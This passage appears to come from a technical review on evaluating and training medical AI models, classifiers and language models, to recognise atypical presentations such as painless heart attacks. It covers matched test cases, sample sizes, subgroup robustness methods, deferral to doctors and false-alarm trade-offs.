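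A model can have a low reversal rate and still be inaccurate, because the rate counts only answers that were right to begin with. A model that gets 10 of 40 clean cases right and keeps all ten answers has a rate of zero. Shen and colleagues therefore also scored how well each model picked out the important facts, and a compressed Qwen model with few reversals scored badly. That score is hard to interpret, because it ranged from 0.64 to 4.98 across the models, while the published formula can't give a value above about 3.3.

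The complications changed how the case was told but not the form of the disease. A heart attack with chest pain is still typical if the patient is frightened and tells the story backwards. A model could therefore pass this test and still miss painless heart attacks. The paired design is worth copying, though, because any change in the answer between versions must come from the complication or from chance.

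*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) sets out a standard procedure for testing apps and language models that advise patients on how urgently they need care. It recommends vignettes based on real patients, two panels of physicians to agree on the right answers, and at least two people to enter each case. It also notes that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations, and that reliable correct answers for them will be hard to establish.

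One of their steps could make the problem worse. To refine the set, they drop any vignette on which success doesn't correlate with a high score on the rest of the test. If the apps that are best at typical cases do no better than the others on a painless heart attack, this rule removes that vignette. A tester who wants to measure atypical cases should score them as a separate set and apply the rule, if at all, only within that set.

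### A matched test for heart attacks

A test for one disease can be organized around the four kinds of feature that Harada and colleagues distinguish. The table shows what this might look like for heart attacks. Each row pairs a patient having a heart attack with a look-alike who has some other disease.

| Features present | Patient with a heart attack | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Primary (typical) | Crushing chest pain | Chest pain from a strained muscle |
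| Suggestive only | Sudden fluid in the lungs and low blood pressure | Severe pneumonia |
| Suggestive and uncommon | Fluid in the lungs and throat discomfort | Pneumonia with a sore throat |
| Uncommon only | Throat discomfort | Throat infection |
| Uncommon and chameleon | Tiredness and burning pain in the upper abdomen | Stomach ulcer |

The tester starts with a real patient whose heart attack was confirmed, and writes a typical and an atypical version of the case. Age, sex, medical history, test results and the amount of detail stay the same, and only the presenting features change. If a model recognises the typical version but misses the atypical one, the atypical features are the likely reason. If it misses both, the error has another cause.

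The atypical version has to state that the patient has no chest pain, and stating an absent finding can itself distort a model's diagnosis. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) hid and restored individual findings in patient cases to see how five small models' preferences among diagnoses changed. Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and rejected 11 as medically invalid, all from a category that the software had flagged as misuse of absent findings. In one, "no recent travel" made a model favour Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The typical version should also state an absent finding, such as "no throat discomfort", to keep the comparison fair.

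The model should answer twice, before and after it receives the electrocardiogram and troponin results. Without those results, a heart attack may not be the most likely explanation for a sore throat, even in a 75-year-old with diabetes, so the tester should score the first answer on whether it lists a heart attack as a possibility and asks for the tests that would detect it.

The look-alikes measure false alarms. They need their own test results, since a patient with pneumonia shouldn't have the electrocardiogram of a heart attack. They should also be as unusual as the atypical heart attacks, or the model could tell the two apart by how strange each case sounds.

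Clinicians who don't know the answers should then read every case and say which diagnoses they would consider, what they would do next and whether they have enough information. If none of them would investigate the heart in a case meant to be a heart attack, the case may leave out something essential, and the tester should recheck it.

But the tester shouldn't discard every case that the clinicians miss. Doctors miss real atypical heart attacks, so doing this would remove the cases the test is for. Each case comes from a patient with a confirmed heart attack, so the right diagnosis doesn't depend on what the clinicians concluded. A reasonable compromise is to keep the cases that the clinicians missed but considered complete, and to report those results separately.

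### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 cases of a single subtype. If the subtype makes up 5% of heart attacks, a random sample would need about 4,900 heart attacks to include that many. If 2% of the patients in an emergency department are having a heart attack, the tester would have to review the records of about 246,000 patients.

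Deliberately searching for atypical cases takes much less work than finding them by chance, and it makes the evaluation a stress test. The tester can still work out the overall sensitivity by weighting each subtype's result by its share in a patient register. The register is needed because a sample chosen for its atypical cases can't show how common they are.

The 246 cases must be different patients, not variants of a few. Kopka and Feufel suggest a minimum of 45 vignettes for practical reasons, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at a sensitivity of 80%. If 5% of those vignettes were atypical, the set would include only two or three atypical cases.

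Matched versions make the comparison between typical and atypical cases more precise. Suppose a model recognises 221 of 246 typical versions and 197 of the 246 atypical ones, a difference of about 10 percentage points. If it got only the typical version right in 34 pairs and only the atypical version right in 10, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points. If the same totals came from two unrelated sets of patients, the margin would be about 6 points. The test needs a similar number of look-alikes, because the margin of error for specificity is calculated with the same formula.

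### What to report

A report should give the number of cases, the sensitivity and a confidence interval for each subtype. For small groups, the Wilson interval, which Bissoto and colleagues used, works better than the simple formula. If a model catches 9 of 10 painless heart attacks, the simple formula puts its sensitivity between 71% and 109%, even though sensitivity can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%, which is wide because ten cases are too few for a precise estimate.

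Testers should report the result for the worst subtype next to the average, but the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance alone. If a model catches 80% of cases in each of ten subtypes in the long run, and the test has 20 cases of each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 66%. Comparing many subtypes with the rest also produces false positives. Bissoto and colleagues corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. A tester who finds a weak group by searching the data should confirm the weakness on cases not used in the search.

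Test results should include the model's confidence on each subtype, because classifiers can stay confident on unfamiliar subtypes while their accuracy falls. Two models might each recognise 80% of painless heart attacks, one with an average confidence of 82% and the other with 97%. Users of the second model would get much less warning that it could be wrong. If a hospital plans to send low-confidence cases to a doctor, the results should also show how many of the model's errors in each subtype the doctor would see.

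Testers should use more than one answer format, because a language model can score differently on the same emergency when it must pick a letter than when it answers freely. In multiple-choice tests, they should also change the order of the options, since Liao and colleagues caution that an option's letter and position can influence the choice. Models can also give different answers to identical questions, so testers should run each case several times. These repeats show how consistent the model is, but they don't increase the number of patients in the sample.

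### Objections to written cases

Invented cases may be unrealistic. Kopka and Feufel criticise textbook vignettes as idealised and unambiguous, and note that the clinicians who write them usually know more than the patient would. Starting from real patients reduces this problem, but a matched test still has to invent one version of each pair. Matching also separates features that tend to occur together. Patients with painless heart attacks are older on average and more often have heart failure, so giving the typical version the same age and history makes it less typical in other ways. Matched pairs are therefore best for testing whether the presentation causes errors. A tester needs unaltered records to estimate how often a hospital's patients would suffer from those errors.

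Published cases raise the opposite concern, because a model may have trained on them and remember the answers. Shen and colleagues avoided this by having clinicians write all 240 cases from scratch. But they based the cases on clinical archetypes, which would tend to leave out unusual forms. Recent records that have never been public avoid both problems, but they can be used only if patients' privacy can be protected. Once a test's cases are published, models can train on them, so testers should keep some of the cases private.

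The most serious objection is that testers can include only the unusual forms they know about. The grid helps a little by prompting them to fill in combinations they might not have considered, but they still have to think of the features. As a check, clinicians can review a random sample of confirmed cases. If they review 1,000 heart attacks and find no form that is missing from the test, any particular missing form probably accounts for less than 0.3% of heart attacks like those in the sample. That limit doesn't cover heart attacks that nobody diagnosed at the time, so any new forms found in autopsies or when patients return to hospital should go into the next version of the test.

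## Which data and training methods help, and at what cost?

Several methods raise accuracy on an uncommon subtype if the training data include it, and simple methods often do as well as complicated ones. None can guarantee good results on a subtype that is missing from the data. Catching more unusual cases also tends to increase false alarms.

### Recording subtypes

A developer can't balance a dataset across subtypes that nobody has recorded. Subtypes are easiest to record at the start, because a nurse can note in seconds whether a patient has chest pain, while a researcher who wants to know years later has to search the patient's file.

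Subtype labels can also improve training directly. A network can learn to name the subtypes, such as painful and painless heart attacks, and then add their probabilities to get the probability of a heart attack. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) reports that this improves accuracy on the broad categories. One possible explanation, from *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), is that a network trained on broad labels learns features shared by all subtypes much better than features of just one, because the shared features appear much more often. Within a single subtype, both kinds of feature are about equally common, so a network trained on subtype labels learns both and can classify harder cases. Painless heart attacks seem to be such cases, since they lack the feature that most heart attacks share.

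Marking where the disease appears in an image may also help. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared programs that detect collapsed lungs. One had outlines of the collapse for 47% of its positive training images. Another had expert-checked outlines for all of its positive images, but a third fewer training images in total. For collapsed lungs without a chest drain, the AUC was 0.60 for the first program and 0.83 for the second. The outlines may not explain the whole difference, because more than half of the second program's images came from additional hospitals, including a few from the hospital that supplied the test images.

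Software can sometimes add missing subtype labels later. The drain detector in Zhao and colleagues' study took 30 minutes to train, found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. A detector for a subtle form of a disease would probably make more mistakes, because drains are easy to see.

### Quotas for uncommon forms

A quota sets a minimum number of cases for each subtype. Making these numbers equal can be expensive and isn't always necessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how well a simple classifier would do after training on each of 117,649 mixes of four groups. Equal quarters gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the groups, but a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%. A hospital may therefore not need as many training cases of painless heart attacks as of painful ones.

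The method can also estimate which group's share of the data to increase next for the fastest improvement. The calculation assumes each feature follows a bell curve, but in experiments on images and text, some unequal mixes also did about as well as equal ones.

There is good evidence that varied training data helps. Su and colleagues found that adding subtypes improved accuracy on new subtypes even when the number of pictures stayed the same, and Daneshjou and colleagues closed a performance gap between skin tones by retraining on varied images. However, a quota for uncommon forms makes them more common in the training data than in practice, so the developer should recalibrate the model to the frequencies at the hospital that will use it.

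### Cases that doctors first missed

A quota can't correct labels that repeat doctors' mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 heart attacks are painless, and doctors never correctly diagnose 48 of these, compared with 20 of the 800 painful ones. The records then mislabel 24% of the painless heart attacks and 2.5% of the painful ones. A model trained on these records will learn that many painless heart attacks are something else.

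Hospitals could recover some of these cases by looking for patients who, for example, went home with a diagnosis of indigestion and came back days later with a heart attack. The first visit would then be relabeled "heart attack". Such cases should be especially useful because a doctor missed them. But some patients will have had a new heart attack after the first visit, and the notes from that visit will reflect the doctor's belief that it was indigestion. Missed patients who never came back would still have the wrong label. Nobody seems to have tested how much these cases improve a model.

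A more reliable label would come from testing patients regardless of what the doctor suspects, such as by giving a troponin test to everyone over a certain age who arrives breathless or faint.

### Synthetic and edited cases

Software can also edit real images to produce uncommon combinations. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added findings such as fluid around the lungs to real chest X-rays while leaving most of the patient's anatomy unchanged. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, although they saw no real images for comparison. Training on both the original and edited images raised the AUC by 3% to 19% in internal tests, and by 1% to 11% in external tests for five of the six findings.

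The edits had side effects. For most other findings, 35% to 50% of the edited images also showed an unrequested enlarged heart. Each edit also added only one finding, so the model learned a reverse shortcut and became less likely to report one disease when another was present.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) also reports that edited images made a classifier rely less on the view of the chest, a shortcut, without making it worse at detecting disease.

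Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) warn in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* that image generators can copy or strengthen the biases in their training data. They compared three ways to decide what else should change when a developer edits one feature of an image. Suppose the developer adds a chest drain to an X-ray of a healthy patient. A generator that follows correlations may add a collapsed lung too, because the two usually go together. One that follows cause and effect will leave the lung unchanged, because drains don't cause collapsed lungs. A third option is to hold everything else fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the causal approach can help, but it requires the developer to know what causes what.

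### Reweighting and the worst group

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Suppose 90% of the cases in a class are typical and training could produce either of two models.

| | Loss, typical cases | Loss, atypical cases | Ordinary average | Average with equal weights | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
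| Model A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.265 | 0.325 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training favors model A because its average loss is lower. Reweighting counts each atypical case nine times as heavily, which gives the two groups equal weight and makes model B the better choice. Oversampling has much the same effect by including each atypical case nine times as often in training.

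Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the largest average loss over the groups:

minimise over models θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is model θ's average loss on group g. In practice, training keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest losses. Model B also does better under GroupDRO's objective.

However, model B does worse on typical cases, which are nine tenths of the total. Repetition also adds no new information, since ten atypical patients shown nine times each are still only ten patients.

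In an early experiment, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016, *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*) weighted training pictures by typicality and tested the network on strange-looking cars, chairs and other objects. Accuracy on these was 65.2% without weights, 68.6% with extra weight on typical pictures and 70.7% with extra weight on atypical ones. It reached 71.5% with extra weight on both extremes, and accuracy on typical pictures hardly changed. The 71.5% is probably slightly too high, because it was the best result from 13 weightings tried on the same test pictures. The network, AlexNet, is also very old.

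### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a less resource-intensive method. It trains a network normally, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work because a network often already represents the useful features but gives a shortcut too much weight in its final decision.

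Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both sets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining tended to help only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, so the benefit came mainly from the data. They had first suspected that neural collapse was involved, but they found little sign of it during training of the usual length.

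### Inferring groups from errors

If nobody has labelled the subtypes, a model's errors can stand in for them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network that sees those examples more often. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains only the last layer and gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

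where p is the probability that the first model gave the right answer, and γ controls how strongly the weights differ. There is also an adjustment for class size. With γ at 4, an example with p = 0.2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with p = 0.95.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) clustered the training examples by the network's representations and then applied a worst-group method to the clusters. This raised accuracy on the worst subtype by up to 22 percentage points.

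Methods that train more on a model's errors could backfire when the labels are wrong. If a model detects a heart attack that the doctor missed, the correct detection is counted as an error. JTT would then show the second network that example more often and teach it to repeat the doctor's mistake.

### Do complex methods beat simple ones?

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model's last layer with 15 prototypes per class and trained them to differ from one another. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when no group labels were available. DFR balanced the classes instead of the groups. "Improved" training lasted longer and used more random changes to the images, such as cropping and flipping.

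| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary training, then DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Improved training | 77.9% | 66.5% | 75.6% | 53.3% |
| Improved training, then prototypes | 94.1% | 84.6% | 76.8% | 63.0% |

Waterbirds tests whether a classifier recognises water birds on land and land birds over water. CelebA tests whether it recognises hair colour in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, and Living-17 tests classifiers on subtypes absent from the training data.

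On the X-rays, improved training did almost as well as DFR, and the prototypes added only 1.2 points. The prototypes helped much more on Waterbirds, but part of that gain may come from the data, because To and colleagues trained them on validation pictures, and the Waterbirds validation set is better balanced than its training set.

Other comparisons also favour simple methods. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared training methods on seven image collections, two of them of skin lesions. Most of the specialised methods, including GroupDRO and DFR, did not reliably beat ordinary training with well-chosen settings. A combination of random changes to the training images helped more consistently. The study compared groups such as men and women rather than forms of a disease, so the result may not fully apply to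 atypical forms.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) introduced a more elaborate way of choosing weights, which beat DFR on the worst group by only 1.0 point on average. In Kina and Petersen's chest drain experiment, a correction after training scored 0.73 on a measure that combines the AUCs for misleading and helpful drains, compared with 0.56 for DFR and 0.37 for ordinary training.

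The best choice also depends on the images. Li and colleagues tested five methods with and without the groups inferred by their CAPRA software. On chest X-rays, DFR without those groups had the highest worst-group accuracy, 77.7%, and adding them lowered it to 74.5%. On skin images, DFR without the groups had a worst-group accuracy of 26.8%, while To and colleagues' prototypes with the groups reached 49.4%.

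A developer can make performance equal across groups by making the model worse for everyone, so equality isn't a good goal in itself. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites a study of medical images in which methods that aimed for equality lowered performance in all groups. *OxEnsemble* recommends setting a minimum level of performance for the worst-performing group instead.

### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. It can get most of its training examples right with a shortcut, which leaves it little to learn from them. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given each class, and then applies Bayes' rule. It has to model the whole image, including the features that define the class.

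Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea on images and text in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The model denoises a noisy copy of the image under each possible label, and the label that gives the smallest error is the prediction. For text, they used a small language model in a similar way.

The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, except for Camelyon, where it shows accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be abusive.

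| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best of three other methods | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on all five without any group labels. But every model in this comparison started from random weights, which put the ordinary classifiers at a disadvantage. To and colleagues started from a pretrained network and got 77.9% on Waterbirds with improved ordinary training, close to the generative classifier's 79.4%. The generative classifier also lowered overall accuracy on CivilComments from 90.6% to 79.8%. Diffusion classifiers are currently too slow for practical use because they process each image many times for every possible label.

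A simulation gives another reason to doubt that generative classifiers would help as much with atypical presentations. The generative method did better than the ordinary one when a class's defining feature varied little between examples, but worse, even on the minority group, when that feature varied four times as much. Chest pain is an inconsistent sign of a heart attack, so a generative classifier may have less of an advantage in diagnosing one than in classifying birds, which look much the same over land and water.

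### Which methods need subtype labels?

Reweighting by subtype and GroupDRO need a subtype label for every training case. Full DFR needs these labels only for the held-out set. JTT, AFR, clustering and generative classifiers can train without them.

Developers often still use subtype labels to choose settings or which version of a model to keep. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) did this for every method it compared, including those designed to work without labels. Using labels this way can make a method seem less dependent on them than it is. JTT scored 86.7% on the worst Waterbirds group in a comparison that used group labels for tuning, but only 32.9% in Li, Kumar and Pathak's comparison, which didn't. Part of that difference comes from pretraining.

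None of these methods can guarantee performance on a subtype that is missing from the training data. GroupDRO minimises the largest loss among the groups in the training data, and a missing group contributes no loss. If the data contain no painless heart attacks, a model that calls every painless patient healthy gets the same score as one that would recognise painless heart attacks.

A model may still do well on a new subtype by luck or because the subtype resembles a known one. *Change is Hard* found that no method clearly beat ordinary training on attributes absent from the training data. To and colleagues' prototypes later did better than ordinary training, but they scored only 63.0% on Living-17, so they don't guarantee good results on new subtypes.

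The mix of cases within a group can also change. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed this mix in the minority group, one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 35%. Similarly, "painless heart attack" could cover both breathless and fainting patients, and a model trained mostly on breathless patients might miss those who faint.

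### Deferring to a doctor or another test

A model can pass a case to a doctor or request another test instead of deciding by itself. The usual rule is to do this when the model's confidence is low, but that misses many errors on new subtypes.

Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels, can also trigger deferral. With two classes, a model can ask for help when the set contains both labels. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, aimed for sets that include the right label 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets included the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of the water birds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised the lowest group's figure to about 85% without retraining.

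Across all the experiments, the choice of training method changed the worst group's result by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Like other calibration methods, separate thresholds can't help with an unseen subtype. Larger sets would also send more cases to the doctor.

Octadion and colleagues cite an earlier finding that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can widen the accuracy gap between groups. But in models trained for group robustness, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. Abstaining may therefore work better with such training.

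Deferral helps only if whoever takes over is more likely to be right than the model. In Brieger and colleagues' register, doctors at first missed about a quarter of the coronary syndromes without chest pain, so a doctor might miss the same patients as the model. A troponin test would be more useful for these patients because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the symptoms suspicious. None of these experiments tested deferral with real doctors and patients.

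### When are more false alarms worth it?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that a change to a model raises its sensitivity from 50% to 80% but lowers its specificity from 95% to 90%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease found | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 | +495 |

Each extra patient found comes with 16.5 extra false alarms. The change is worthwhile if finding one more patient does more than 16.5 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. This is likely if the disease is deadly but treatable and a false alarm leads only to a blood test. It is much less likely if a false alarm leads to surgery, or if doctors start to ignore the model because more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

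The general break-even ratio is

(fall in specificity × share without the disease) / (rise in sensitivity × share with the disease)

If 10% of patients had the disease instead of 1%, the ratio would be only 1.5. The same change could therefore make sense in an emergency department but not in mass screening. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* considers alarm thresholds for different clinical subgroups, which would let a hospital account for such differences.

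The trade-off is much worse if the change helps only atypical patients. If 10 of the 100 patients are atypical and sensitivity rises from 50% to 80% only for them, the model finds three more patients. With the same 495 extra false alarms, that is 165 extra false alarms for each additional patient found.

A second test can reduce the harm. Suppose everyone the model flags gets a blood test with 95% sensitivity and specificity. After both steps, the changed model finds about 28 more patients than before and causes only about 25 more false alarms, but it requires 525 more blood tests. This assumes the blood test works equally well for atypical patients.

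Developers should also check whether they could get the same result by lowering the old model's threshold, which needs no retraining. A new training method is an improvement only if the resulting model catches more cases at the same false-alarm rate.

### Comparison with medicine's reforms

Training on more varied examples is well tested in machine learning, and the evidence that it helps is arguably stronger for models than for medical students. Varied images have improved classifiers' performance on new subtypes of objects and on darker skin, but there seems to be no trial of whether pictures of darker skin make medical students better at diagnosis.

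Training on edited images partly resembles teaching look-alike diseases side by side. Cooke and colleagues trained their model on X-rays paired with copies that differed mainly in one finding. The main difference is that most of these pairs contrast a disease with its absence, not with another disease. The medical debate about mixed practice is only an analogy, because developers normally shuffle training examples anyway.

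Courses built around missed diagnoses resemble Just Train Twice (JTT), a method that retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. Researchers have measured JTT's effect on accuracy, with mixed results, but Mutlak and colleagues did not test the diagnostic accuracy of the students in their course on misdiagnosis.

Some tests don't depend on anyone recognizing the disease first, such as an electrocardiogram for every older patient who arrives breathless. They have no real counterpart in model training because they add information rather than change how anyone learns to interpret it. A hospital that uses a model could still apply this rule and order the test whatever the model's score. Of these reforms, only this one could catch a presentation that neither the doctor nor the model has seen before, provided that the patient meets the rule's criteria and the disease shows up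 on the test.
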